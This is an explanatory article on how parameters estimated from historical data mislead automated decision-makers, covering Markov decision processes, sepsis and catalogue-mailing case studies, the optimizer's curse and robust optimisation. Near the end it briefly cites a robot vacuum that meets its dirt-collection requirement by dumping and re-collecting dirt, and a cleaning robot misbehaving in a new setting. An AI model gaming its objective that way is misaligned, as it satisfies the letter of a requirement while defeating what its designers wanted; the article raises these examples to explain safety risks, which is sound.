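# Data uncertainty in AI safety: how parameters estimated from historical data mislead designers, and what robust decision methods offer

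## What a learned system estimates from data and how its designers use the estimates

Data uncertainty is doubt about the numbers behind an automated decision when those numbers come from past records. A system that recommends drug doses, steers a car or answers questions relies on quantities such as the chance that a patient recovers after a given treatment, or the rating a person would give a reply. Designers don't know these quantities exactly, so they estimate them from the data they have, then usually look for the behaviour that scores best on the estimates. This matters to AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing harm, because a system acts on its estimates even when they are wrong.

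### The decision model

Most of the theory uses one mathematical model, the Markov decision process (MDP). Sepsis treatment in intensive care is a good example for explaining it. Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection injures its own organs. Every few hours, a doctor decides how much fluid and vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) to give, sees how the patient responds, and decides again.

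*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives the standard definition of a Markov decision process. A *state* s summarises the situation at one moment, here the patient's condition. An *action* a is something the decision-maker can do, here giving a pair of doses. The *transition probability* P(s, a, s′) is the chance that the next state is s′ after action a in state s. A *reward* r(s, a, s′) is a number that designers assign to that step to express what counts as a good outcome. The *discount factor* γ, normally below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards, so a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ. A *policy* is a rule for which action to take, or with what probability, in each state. Its *value* from a given state is the average total discounted reward from following it from that state onward.

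The Markov assumption is that the current state and action determine the probabilities of what happens next, regardless of earlier history. The state must therefore include everything relevant from the past, because the model treats two patients in the same state as having identical prospects.

The best achievable value v(s) satisfies the Bellman equation:

v(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s, a, s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ]

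In words, the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the possible next states, and the value of a state is the value of its best action. The unknown v appears on both sides of the equation, so value iteration solves for it by repeated substitution. It starts from any guess, computes the right-hand side, uses the result as the next guess, and repeats. Each round multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.99 about 460 rounds cut it a hundredfold. Given the solution v, the policy that picks the maximising action in every state is optimal from every starting state, and it needs neither memory nor randomness.

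Grand-Clément gives an example small enough to solve by hand. From a starting state, one action leads to a good state with probability p and to a bad state otherwise; the other action reverses these probabilities. The good state gives a reward of 1, the bad state gives 0, and both lead back to the start. With discount factor γ, always taking the first action has an expected discounted reward of γp/(1 − γ²). For γ = 0.9 and p = 0.6, this is about 2.8, compared with 1.9 for the second action. The first action is better whenever p exceeds one half, so the choice depends entirely on p, which in practice designers have to estimate from data.

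### From records to a policy

In *ICU-Sepsis*, Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024) applied the full procedure to real hospital records, largely following a method that Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. They used the records of about 17,000 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care stays between 2001 and 2012, and divided each stay into four-hour blocks. A clustering algorithm grouped blocks with similar measurements, which gave 716 states, including three that mark the end of a stay. Combining five dose levels for each of the two treatments gave 25 actions.

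Then comes the counting. Let C(s, a, s′) be the number of times that patients in state s who received action a turned up next in state s′, and C(s, a) the number of times that doctors took action a in state s at all. The estimated transition probability is

P̂(s, a, s′) = C(s, a, s′) / C(s, a).

If doctors gave a pair of doses 40 times in some state, and the patient moved to s′ 10 of those times, the estimated probability of that transition is 0.25. Choudhary and colleagues trusted an action in a state only if the records held at least 20 instances of it; the 2018 version required 5. They set the reward at 1 for a patient who survives and 0 otherwise, and they set γ to 1, which works because every stay ends. Value is then the probability of survival. Value iteration produced a policy with a value of 0.88, against 0.78 for choosing doses at random.

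Both figures are for survival within the estimated model. The computer optimised the policy on that same model, which tends to make the chosen policy look better than it is. Choudhary and colleagues built the model as a test bed for algorithms and warn against drawing medical conclusions from it.

The *nominal model* is the model with the single best estimates filled in, and the *plug-in policy* is the policy that would be optimal if the nominal model were exactly true. Agarwal, Kakade and Yang (2019), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*, call the plug-in approach the most natural one. It is still in use. *Lyapunov-Based Sample Complexity Analysis for Weakly-Coupled MDPs* (2026), for example, applies the same count-and-divide formula to systems made of many linked MDPs. Ordinary MDP theory takes the transition probabilities as known. As Suilen,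 Badings and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a data-driven system has only estimates of them, and the plug-in approach treats those estimates as exact. Robust methods instead calculate with a set of plausible probabilities.

Agarwal and colleagues assume a simulator that supplies the same number of samples, N, for every state and action. Hospital data don't meet this assumption because doctors chose which treatments to try, so there are many records of common treatments and almost none of unusual ones.

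Deployment is the simple part, because the software only has to assign the patient's latest measurements to a state, look up the policy's action, and show it to the doctor. The AI Clinician, the system developed in the 2018 work, suggests doses this way using 750 states. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes an experiment on prescribing that used these suggestions.

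*Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more cautious pipeline for deciding whether to give a diuretic, a drug that drains excess fluid, on a given day to a patient short of breath. The researchers used data from 36,570 hospital stays and a model with only 60 states and two actions. They learned a policy from the 2015 to 2018 records and evaluated it on those from 2019. They also steered the policy away from actions with little data behind them, so it isn't a pure plug-in policy. It left the decision to the doctor in 36 states, matched what most doctors did in 22, and differed in 2. The study used only stored records, and no patient was treated on the policy's advice.

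### Three sources of error

The first source of uncertainty is too few observations. In *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care*, Drudi, Mollura and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the sepsis model from 20,496 stays, with 750 patient states and 25 actions, or 18,750 combinations of state and action. Each stay covers at most 72 hours, or 18 four-hour blocks, and four-fifths of the data went into training. Spread evenly, the records would supply at most about 16 observations per combination, from which the designers must estimate the probability of reaching each of some 750 next states. Drudi and colleagues dropped transitions that occurred fewer than five times, partly so that the policy would choose among treatments that doctors commonly use.

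The standard error measures the typical size of such *estimation error*. For a probability p estimated from n independent observations, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). If p = 0.5 and n = 20, the standard error is about 0.11, so estimates as far off as 0.4 or 0.6 are common. Halving the standard error requires four times as many observations.

Faulty records are the second source, and here a larger sample may not help. Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, work through the case of a yes-or-no outcome that clerks or annotators sometimes get wrong. The recorded rate equals the true rate, plus the share of records that are false yeses, minus the share that are false noes. Suppose that 10% of patients die and that every entry has a 5% chance of being wrong, whether the patient died or survived. The records will then show 14% dead, because there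 are far more survivors to mislabel. Although the mistakes are random, they cancel only when the true rate is exactly one half. More records of the same quality would only make the 14% estimate more precise.

Missing data causes similar problems. Discarding incomplete records limits what analysts learn to the kind of patient whose records are complete, while filling the gaps adds the analysts' own assumptions to the data. Drudi and colleagues carried each measurement forward until the next one arrived, roughly as doctors do, and interpolated the values still missing.

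*Medical world models* (2026), a work on systems that learn how patients' conditions evolve, warns that physicians' habits, institutional practice and the selection of patients for treatment distort clinical data. For example, if doctors give a strong drug mainly to patients who look worse than their measurements suggest, and the system's state contains only the measurements, the drug will appear to cause deaths it did not cause.

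The third source is *distribution shift*, which means that conditions in use differ from the conditions that produced the data. In *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm*, Peine, Hallawa and colleagues (2021) trained an algorithm to choose ventilator settings from the 2001–2012 records. They concede that doctors have since absorbed the lessons of the major ventilation trials, so doctors' choices in newer data would probably be closer to the algorithm's. In the diuretics study, 5.2% of patients died in the years used for learning and 6.2% in the test year. This gap is about three standard errors, which makes it hard to attribute to chance.

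Some changes of this kind do no harm. An optimal policy for an MDP is best from every starting state, so if patients arrive sicker but each state still evolves as before, the best action in each state stays the same. But a new drug or a new strain of bacteria changes the transition probabilities themselves, so the old counts no longer give accurate estimates of them.

*The Statistical Compass* (2026) gives a longer list, adding feedback, misspecified models and institutional incentives, among others. The three-way split is coarse, but it groups errors by how to fix them. More records of the same kind fix the first type of error, better records fix the second, and newer records fix the third.

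### Randomness and ignorance

Even a perfect model could not predict with certainty what will happen to the next patient. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a self-driving car. If engineers apply the same force to the car many times, it will not reach exactly the same speed each time, because of small effects that nobody can track. This uncertainty is *irreducible*, or aleatoric. If the engineers know only that the car's mass lies between 950 and 1,050 kg, their uncertainty about the mass is *reducible*, or epistemic, because weighing the car more accurately would narrow the range.

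In an MDP, the transition probabilities describe the irreducible uncertainty, such as the chance that a patient in a given state, on a given treatment, gets worse. The reducible uncertainty is about what that chance is. A designer who writes down "30%" records the randomness but not how reliable the estimate is, though it could be based on ten patients or ten thousand.

*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) stresses that a richer model can predict what a simpler one treats as noise. A die roll is random to a gambler, but a physicist who knew every position and velocity could in principle predict the roll. Similarly, adding a blood test to the definition of the patient's state may remove some of the apparent chance in recovery.

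More data does not always remove epistemic uncertainty, even though it is commonly defined as the uncertainty that more data would remove. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) proves that this definition fails when all the data come from the wrong region. In Young's example, a hidden coin toss fixes the outcome in one region, but every training record comes from a second region, where outcomes are fair coin tosses unrelated to the hidden one. The forecast for the first region stays at fifty-fifty however many of those records are collected, while a single observation from the first region would reveal the outcome. If a small fraction η of the records comes from the first region, the number of records needed grows in proportion to 1/η.

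If a hospital's doctors never give a treatment to patients in a certain condition, another decade of records under the same practice would not show how the treatment affects those patients, but a trial could.

### What counts as a parameter

In a small MDP, the *parameters* are the table entries, mainly the transition probabilities and sometimes the rewards. Each has a meaning on its own and depends only on the records for one state and one action, so designers can see when a row has no data.

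A deep network replaces the table with a formula containing thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights so that the network's outputs fit the data. The network may predict the next state, estimate the value of each action, or choose the action itself. Machine-learning researchers usually use "epistemic uncertainty" to mean uncertainty about these weights (*Machine Learning*, 2025). A single weight has no meaning by itself, and each record can slightly change nearly all of them. The network therefore produces an estimate for any state and action, including combinations that never occurred in the data, and its output may not mark those estimates as guesses.

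A *reward model* is a network of this type that predicts how highly people would rate an output, such as a chatbot's reply. People compare pairs of replies, and designers commonly fit the weights to these comparisons by modeling the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B as 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is the model's score. If A scores one point higher than B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 73%. The designers then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring replies. This is the plug-in step again, because they use the learned score in place of what people want.

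All three sources of error carry over to chatbots. There may be few comparisons on a given topic, raters may be hasty or unrepresentative, and users may come to want different things. The distinction between randomness and ignorance also carries over, since two sensible people can disagree about the same pair of replies, and that disagreement remains however precisely the designers know how often it occurs. The designers of the sepsis model chose the reward themselves and had to estimate how patients change. When a chatbot writes a reply, the transitions are trivial because each new word is added to the text so far, but its designers must estimate the reward from data.

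## Why a decision optimised on estimates tends to disappoint

Estimates such as the sepsis policy's survival rate of 0.88 tend to be too high, even when the errors in the underlying numbers average out to zero. Part of the reason is that choosing the option with the highest estimate often means choosing one whose estimate happens to be too high. Small errors in the transition probabilities also build up when decisions unfold over many steps. And the plan with the best estimated outcome often uses some resource to its limit, so a tiny error in the data can make the plan unworkable.

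### Picking the highest estimate

Suppose a decision-maker has n options with unknown true values μ₁, …, μₙ, and a study produces an estimate Vᵢ of each. The estimates are *unbiased*, which means that over many repetitions of the study, the estimates for each option would average out to its true value. The decision-maker chooses the option with the highest estimate, c. Let b be the option with the highest true value. The disappointment is V_c − μ_c, the amount by which the chosen option's true value falls short of its estimate.

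In 2006 James Smith and Robert Winkler of Duke University showed that this disappointment is positive on average, and named the effect the *optimizer's curse*. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, traces the term to their paper and mentions an article from the following year that covered much of the same ground and that almost nobody cited. The proof, as Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets it out, takes one line:

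V_c − μ_c ≥ V_c − μ_b ≥ V_b − μ_b

The first step holds because no option is truly worth more than b, and the second because no estimate is higher than V_c. The last expression is the error in the estimate of a fixed option, which averages zero. So the average disappointment cannot be negative, and it is positive whenever noise can put some other option ahead of b. The proof holds whatever the shape of the error distribution, even if the analysts were not optimistic about any option.

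The effect grows with the number of options. If all the options have the same true value and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the average disappointment is 0.56 for two options, 0.85 for three, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. With 30 options it is about 2, an example that *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* takes from Russell and Norvig's standard textbook on AI. Suppose, for example, that ten treatments are equally good and that each estimated survival rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The treatment with the highest estimate will then look, on average, 7.7 points better than it is.

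Equal true values are the worst case, because even a large study could not tell the options apart. When the options really differ, the best one wins more often and its own estimate is unbiased, so the disappointment shrinks. It shrinks more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. A reader found a mistake in their simulation, and Smith and Winkler's *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (2007) gives new figures for three options spaced evenly apart:

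| Gap between neighbouring options (in standard deviations of the error) | Disappointment as first printed | Corrected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The average disappointment also depends on how the errors are correlated. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the decision-maker picks it. If the errors always agree, the chosen estimate is too high only half the time, and there is no disappointment on average. If they are always opposite, one estimate is too high every time. Errors often agree in practice. For example, estimates for different ways of developing an oil field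 may all use the same figure for how much oil is there.

Disappointment is different from loss, which is μ_b − μ_c, the value given up by not choosing the best option. When all the options are equally good, the decision-maker loses nothing whichever one they choose and is only wrong about what to expect. The proof above shows that V_c is on average at least μ_b, so the average disappointment is at least as large as the average loss. A designer who sees a large gap between promised and delivered value therefore can't tell from the gap alone how much better another choice would have been.

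### The three-state example with 20 observations

Grand-Clément's three-state example is small enough to show both quantities. Only the good state gives a reward. Action 1 reaches it with probability p, and action 2 reaches it with probability 1 − p. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the value of an action is 0.9/0.19, or about 4.74, times its probability of reaching the good state.

Suppose a designer has 20 records of action 1, and 11 of them led to the good state, so the estimate of p is 0.55. On the nominal model, action 1 is worth 2.61 and action 2 is worth 2.13, so the plug-in policy always takes action 1. If the true p is 0.4, that policy yields only 1.89, which is 0.71 less than the designer expected and 0.95 less than the 2.84 that action 2 would have yielded.

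Such a result is not unusual, since 11 or more successes in 20 occur about 13% of the time when p is 0.4. Averaged over all possible samples, with ties settled by a coin toss, the designer picks the worse action 19% of the time, overestimates the value of the chosen action by 0.28, and loses 0.18. When p is 0.5, the choice makes no difference, but the designer overestimates the value by 0.42 on average, or 18% of the true value. The effect is strong even with only two actions because their errors are exactly opposite, so whatever makes action 1 look too good makes action 2 look too bad. Tossing a coin between the actions at every visit to the start would yield 2.37 whatever p is, which is the kind of hedge that robust methods are designed to find.

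### How errors build up over many steps

Value iteration passes an overestimate of one state's value back to the states that lead to it. But errors build up even when the policy is fixed rather than optimised, because each step starts where the previous one ended.

The standard bound on this accumulation is the *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 in work on how learning systems should explore. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for two MDPs with the same states and actions and with rewards between 0 and 1. One can be the true MDP and the other the nominal model. In every state, the expected rewards differ by at most ε_R, and the next-state probabilities differ by at most ε_P, which is the sum of the absolute differences over all next states. Then the values of any given policy in the two MDPs differ by at most

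ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ ε_P / (2(1 − γ)²).

The proof follows the error through one step. Let D be the largest difference in value over all states. The reward on this step can be wrong by ε_R. A share ε_P/2 of the probability goes to the wrong next states, and each misplaced unit costs at most 1/(1 − γ), the highest value that any state can have. What follows is wrong by at most γD. Hence

D ≤ ε_R + γ ε_P / (2(1 − γ)) + γD,

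and solving for D gives the bound. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) reflects how much a single wrong turn can cost, and the other reflects how many steps there are on which to take one. Moving γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the probability term by 110, while the highest possible value rises only tenfold. The bound remains a routine tool. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) uses a version for rewards of any maximum size, in which the probability term grows in proportion to that maximum.

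For patient systems, meaning those with γ near 1, the bound soon becomes useless. If γ is 0.99 and the model misplaces 1% of the probability at every step (so ε_P = 0.02), the bound allows an error of 99, when no policy can be worth more than 100. Lobel and Parr identify the cause. The recursion counts another 1% as misplaced at every step, and eventually counts more than the whole. They track the overlap between the two distributions of states instead. At least a fraction 1 − ε_P/2 of the overlap survives each step, which leads to a smaller bound:

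1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_P/2)).

In the same case this bound is about 50. No smaller bound is possible, because a two-state MDP reaches it. In that MDP, a machine earns 1 at every step forever, but the model gives it a 1% chance per step of breaking down for good. The true value is 100, but the error of one percentage point, repeated over a long horizon, halves the modelled value to about 50.

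The same bound on the error in value limits how much worse the plug-in policy can be than the truly optimal one. At worst, the model's estimate is too low for the optimal policy and too high for the plug-in policy, each by the full bound, so the loss is at most twice the bound.

These are upper limits on the error, and the typical error can be far smaller. In the three-state example, an estimate of 0.55 for a true p of 0.4 makes ε_P equal to 0.3. The simulation lemma then limits the error to 13.5, which is more than the highest possible value of 10, and Lobel and Parr's version limits it to 5.7. The actual error was 0.71, because the estimate was wrong in only one of the three states and the wrong turn lost only one unit of reward before the process returned to the start.

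### Optimal plans at the edge of what is allowed

Many planning problems have hard limits, such as a budget or the strength of a beam. In a *linear program*, the planner maximises a profit or minimises a cost that is a weighted sum of the quantities to choose, and the limits also apply to weighted sums of those quantities. Solvers usually return a corner of the allowed region, where several limits are met exactly. MOSEK's *Robust linear Optimization*, a chapter in the manual for an optimisation program, describes a company that turns raw materials into drugs. The optimal plan buys about 439 kg of a material that nominally contains 0.02 g of active agent per kilogram, uses all of the agent, and makes a profit of 8.8%. The company cannot make what it planned if the material contains any less than the nominal amount, which happens half the time when errors in either direction are equally likely.

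Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, tested how serious this is on 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a well-known public collection. Their survey *Robust optimization* (2002) describes the procedure. They treated a coefficient as exact if it belonged to an equation or was a simple fraction, since such numbers probably express the structure of the problem. They treated the rest as uncertain, because numbers like 8.598819 looked like measurements that nobody could know to seven digits. They solved each problem with the printed numbers, then changed the uncertain coefficients at random by up to 0.01% and checked whether the solution still met the constraints. In 13 of the 90 problems, it violated some constraint by more than 50% of the amount the constraint specified.

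One of the problems, PILOT4, has 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. One constraint requires a weighted sum to be at least 23.387405. Errors of up to 0.1% in the coefficients can make the sum fall short by 450% of that figure, or about 105, and in 18% of random trials it fell short by more than 150%. (The survey prints 0.01% for these results, but the original paper has 0.1%.) For errors of 0.1% to add up to 105, the absolute values of the terms must total around 105,000. The solution therefore meets the constraint when the coefficients are exact, but only because large positive and negative terms nearly cancel, leaving about 23.

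Their antenna example is more extreme. The designer chooses how strongly to amplify each of 40 rings so that the antenna picks up signals from one range of directions and as little as possible from elsewhere. The optimal design has a sensitivity of about 1 in the wanted directions and 0.018 elsewhere. When the amplifiers are off by at most 0.1%, the unwanted sensitivity rises to between 97 and 536. A design that allows for such errors keeps it at about 0.065, whether or not they occur.

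Ben-Tal and Nemirovski used artificial errors in these tests, and most of the 90 problems passed. A broken constraint in a planning model is also sometimes easy to repair, for instance by buying a little more material. The more important result is that, for the fragile NETLIB problems, solutions that stay within the constraints under errors of up to 0.1% were never more than 1% worse than the original optimum. Optimising on the nominal numbers therefore gave up protection against these errors for a gain of at most 1%.

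An ordinary MDP has no constraints of this kind. In the three-state example, the plug-in policy switches abruptly from one action to the other when the estimate of p crosses one half, but if the true p is also close to one half, the wrong action is almost as good as the right one. Small errors also do little harm in smooth problems whose optimum lies away from any limit, which is a main argument for using good estimates as they are. They become dangerous when designers limit a policy, for example by capping the total dose of a drug, and the optimal policy uses the whole allowance.

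### How noisy a value estimate is

A mail-order company that sells women's clothing gave researchers the records to measure these effects in a real MDP. Every two or three weeks, the company decides which customers to send a catalogue. Each catalogue costs money to print and post, and may prompt an order now or months later. The records covered more than 1.7 million customers and 160 million decisions.

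*Bias and Variance in Value Function Estimation* (Mannor, Simester and colleagues, 2004) begins with the fixed policy that the company already used. It describes each customer by the time since the last purchase, the number of purchases and the average amount spent. Each variable had four levels, which gave 4³ = 64 states, and the two actions were to mail or not to mail.

For a fixed policy, let P be the matrix of transition probabilities between states and R the list of expected rewards. The values are Y = (I − γP)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The matrix X = (I − γP)⁻¹ has a concrete meaning: the entry Xᵢⱼ is the discounted number of visits to state j that a customer who starts in state i will make. The plug-in estimate Ŷ uses the same formula with estimated probabilities and rewards. Errors in the rewards alone would cancel on average because Ŷ is proportional to the rewards. Errors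 in the probabilities do not cancel, because the probabilities sit inside a matrix inverse. Mannor and colleagues derived an approximation for the result:

average of Ŷ ≈ Y + γ² X Q Y + γ X B,

where Qᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ/Nᵢ)(Xⱼᵢ − Σₖ Pᵢₖ Xₖᵢ) and Bᵢ = Σⱼ Qᵢⱼ rᵢⱼ. Here Nᵢ is the number of recorded transitions out of state i, and rᵢⱼ is the average reward on moving from i to j. The two terms after Y are the bias.

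They derived the variance too, and the journal version, Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates*, has a tidier formula. For a policy that takes one definite action in each state, it comes to

variance of Ŷᵢ ≈ Σⱼ Xᵢⱼ² wⱼ / Nⱼ,

where wⱼ is the variance of the outcome of one step from state j, counting both the reward and the discounted value of the next state. States add more noise if customers visit them often, if what happens there is unpredictable, or if there are few records of them. In the three-state example with its 20 records, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.53 around the estimate of 2.61 for action 1. The bias there is zero, because the value of a fixed action is simply proportional to p.

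Bias and variance both shrink in proportion to 1/N, but the typical size of the noise is the square root of the variance, so it shrinks only as 1/√N. With 10,000 records per state, the bias is 10,000 times smaller than with one record, while the noise is only 100 times smaller. This is why Mannor and colleagues concluded that, for a fixed policy, correcting the bias isn't worthwhile.

Mannor and colleagues found considerable noise in the estimates. When they split the records into segments of 1.48 million transitions and estimated the value of the company's policy from each, the standard deviation was 5.1% of the value. With segments of 16.26 million transitions it was still 2.9%, although eleven times as much data should have reduced it to about 1.5%. The variance formula also fitted the catalogue data less well than artificial data, which they attributed to the customers not following a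 true Markov process. In 2007 they shuffled individual observations instead of keeping each customer's history together, so that the Markov assumption held by construction. The formula then fitted well. With a discount factor of 0.98, 69% of the estimates fell within one predicted standard deviation of the full-data value and 96% within two, compared with 68% and 95% for a normal distribution.

The 2007 experiment also shows that a practical case can be far from the worst case. As Mannor and colleagues raised the discount factor from 0.5 to 0.996, the noise rose only from 3.6% of the policy's value to 5.3%. The bias rose more steeply, from 0.1% to 2.4%, but stayed below the noise. Over the same range, the probability term in the simulation lemma grows about 250-fold relative to the highest possible value. Independent errors in different states largely offset each other, but the lemma's bound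 must hold even when all the errors are in the same direction.

### What optimisation adds

None of this involves choosing a policy. At the end of the 2004 paper, Mannor and colleagues warned that choosing one may introduce a further bias, since actions with too few records may look better than they are. Simester, Sun and Tsitsiklis measured that bias with the same company's data in *Dynamic Catalog Mailing Policies* (2006). Their explanation is similar to the optimizer's curse. An algorithm that maximises estimated value tends to select actions whose rewards were overestimated by chance, or whose estimated transitions lead too often to valuable states.

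They used a finer model that described each customer with 13 variables. A procedure that repeatedly split the customers into groups of similar estimated value produced 500 states for active customers, who had bought something in the past three years, and 500 for the rest. They optimised only the decisions about active customers. The model still had a million transition probabilities, though most of the transitions were impossible.

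Simester and colleagues then optimised a policy twice, once on the records of 1.63 million customers and once on a random 100,000 of them. At an interest rate of 0.87% a month, or about 10% a year, the company's existing policy was worth an estimated $141 per customer. The estimated value was $260 for the policy from the large sample and $275 for the policy from the small one. Using less data can't earn the company more money, but it makes the estimates noisier, and the highest of a set of estimates tends to be higher when they are noisier.

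To estimate the two policies' true value, they used *cross-validation*, which means evaluating a policy on data not used to choose it. They had set aside data from another 100,000 customers at the start, which gave new estimates of the rewards and transitions, with errors of their own.

| Monthly interest rate | Existing policy, fresh data | Large-sample policy, promised | Large-sample policy, fresh data | Small-sample policy, promised | Small-sample policy, fresh data |
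|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | $11.14 | $12.36 | $11.88 | $13.20 | $11.57 |
| 3% | $55.25 | $74.14 | $71.16 | $78.31 | $67.76 |
| 0.87% | $140.45 | $260.03 | $248.81 | $275.45 | $235.07 |

On fresh data the order reverses, and the policy based on more customers does better at every interest rate. At the lowest rate, the estimated value was 5% too high for the large sample and 17% too high for the small one. Both policies still beat the existing one comfortably. At 15% a month, where only the near future counts and the existing policy was already close to the best, the estimated improvement from the small sample was $1.91 per customer, but the improvement on fresh data was $0.43. When little improvement is possible, most of an estimated gain may come from selecting a policy whose estimate happened to be too high.

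Mannor and colleagues ran a similar check on the 64-state model in 2007, comparing a policy's value on the data used to choose it with its value on other data. With about 1.6 million observations, a hundredth of the total, the optimised policy looked better than it was by about 6.3% of the optimal value. With a fifth of the data, the overestimate was 1.6%, and the chosen policy was 0.9% worse than the one they got from the full data. Fresh data can correct an inflated estimate but can't recover the lost value, because that would require knowing the true parameters. As the discount factor γ rose, the overestimate peaked at 1.8% for γ = 0.95, then fell to 0.4% for γ = 0.996.

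Cross-validation works here because the researchers estimated each state's parameters separately, by averaging and counting, so a new sample brings new errors. Simester and colleagues point out that it fails when analysts fit a formula across all states. If the true response is curved and the formula is a straight line, the line will be wrong in the same places in every sample from the same source.

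### The field test

The company then tried the method on 60,000 active customers for six months, over 12 mailing dates. It divided them into three groups of about 20,000 by estimated value and, within each group, randomly assigned some customers to the new policy and the others to the existing one. Time was short, so the new policy came from the 100,000-customer sample, at an interest rate of 3% a month.

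Simester and colleagues compared total profit, defined as the profit earned in the six months plus the estimated future value of the customers at the end of that period. The new policy raised total profit from low-value customers by 7%, against a predicted 11%. For customers of moderate value it rose by 10%, twice the predicted 5%. For the most valuable customers it fell by 16%, against a predicted gain of 3%.

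These totals depend heavily on the model because they include its own estimates of future value. During the test, low-value customers brought in 96% less profit than their control group, because the new policy sent them many more catalogues, meant to bring in later orders. The six-month test was too short to show whether those orders came.

That caveat does not apply to the best customers, whose profit during the test itself was down 26% when the model had predicted no change. The new policy mailed them much less often than the old one. But in the past the company had sent these customers a catalogue more than 85% of the time, so at most 15% of the records (in one state only 7%) showed what happened when it did not. Almost all of those records came from just nine of the 108 mailing dates. The company had therefore estimated the value of not mailing from a few unusual occasions, then used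 that estimate to set policy for a whole group of customers. Cross-validation was unlikely to catch the problem, because the records of the customers set aside for it came from the same mailing dates.

The losses narrowed over time. In the last four weeks, the valuable customers on the new policy received 20% fewer catalogues than those on the old one, yet brought in 2% more gross profit before mailing costs. The company wanted to adopt the method for its less valuable customers but keep its existing policy for the best ones. Simester and colleagues concluded that the company would have to vary its mailings to the best customers and observe the results before it could find a better policy for them.

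## The research priorities that AI safety drew from the problem

The mail-order company tried its new policy on some customers and found that it handled the best ones badly, but the mistake cost only money. Hospitals and carmakers can't experiment so freely. From about 2015, researchers concerned with AI in such settings began to treat unreliable estimates as a safety problem and called for ways to gain assurance about a system before it goes into use.

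### What a guarantee depends on

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) lists work to pursue. The article first appeared in 2015, after a conference on the future of AI, and more than 8,000 people signed an open letter supporting its priorities.

One priority is *verification*, the task of proving that a system meets formal requirements. A proof about an AI system has the form "if the environment satisfies φ, then the behaviour satisfies ψ". For a sepsis policy, φ could be that every estimated transition probability is within some margin of its true value, and ψ that at least 85% of patients survive. If φ is false, the proof remains valid but no longer guarantees that survival rate. The requirement ψ can also be wrong. A robot vacuum cleaner required to pick up as much dirt as possible could meet that requirement by repeatedly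 dumping out its dirt and picking it up again.

The assumptions φ rarely cause difficulty in ordinary software, because engineers know the machine that will run the program. But they know a hospital ward or a street only in part. They can prove that a system acts correctly given the information it has, but that proof doesn't establish whether the information is true. Or they can let the system learn and prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its result is within ε of the truth. Russell and colleagues object that such statistical bounds mostly cover unrealistically simple settings, and even there require prohibitively large samples.

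Hoeffding's inequality gives a rough estimate of how much data is enough. To estimate one probability to within ε with confidence 1 − δ, ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) independent observations are enough, which is about 26,500 for one percentage point and 99% confidence. Drudi and colleagues' sepsis model has 18,750 combinations of state and action. To estimate one probability for each combination that precisely, with 99% confidence that all the estimates are accurate, the formula gives about 75,700 observations per combination, or 1.4 billion in total. The training records contained fewer than 300,000 four-hour blocks. Even 1.4 billion records would support a guarantee only for patients like the recorded ones.

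### Knowing when the system is out of its depth

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) sorts accidents by what went wrong in the design. Designers may choose the wrong objective, which does harm even with unlimited data. They may know the right objective but find it impractical to check often, so the system extrapolates badly from a few samples. Or they may specify the right objective, but the system still makes bad decisions because it has too little data, poorly chosen data, or too crude a model.

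Distribution shift, in which a system meets conditions that differ from its training data, is one of the five problems Amodei and colleagues describe. Designers usually have few or no correct answers from the new conditions to check the system against. The researchers want the system to perform well there often, and to detect when it is performing badly so that it can act conservatively or ask a person. Their running example is a cleaning robot trained on factory floors. In an office it might use the same harsh chemicals, or try to wash someone's pet with soap. They worry most about silent failures, such as a speech recogniser that transcribes noisy recordings wrongly but reports high confidence.

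Many standard corrections assume that only the inputs change. In a medical model, for example, the mix of patients may differ, but patients with the same condition must have the same chance of each outcome. Analysts can then give more weight to the training records that resemble the new patients. Amodei and colleagues call this assumption very strong and untestable, because checking it would require outcomes from the new setting, which the designers lack. They are more hopeful about methods that assume less. In a linear regression, for example, the analyst can leave the noise distribution unspecified and assume only that the noise averages zero for every input. This is enough to recover the right line even if the inputs shift.

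Amodei and colleagues largely assume that a safe response exists once the system recognises its ignorance, though they concede that there may be no time to ask a person. A car at speed may have no safe response, because it can't simply stop making decisions.

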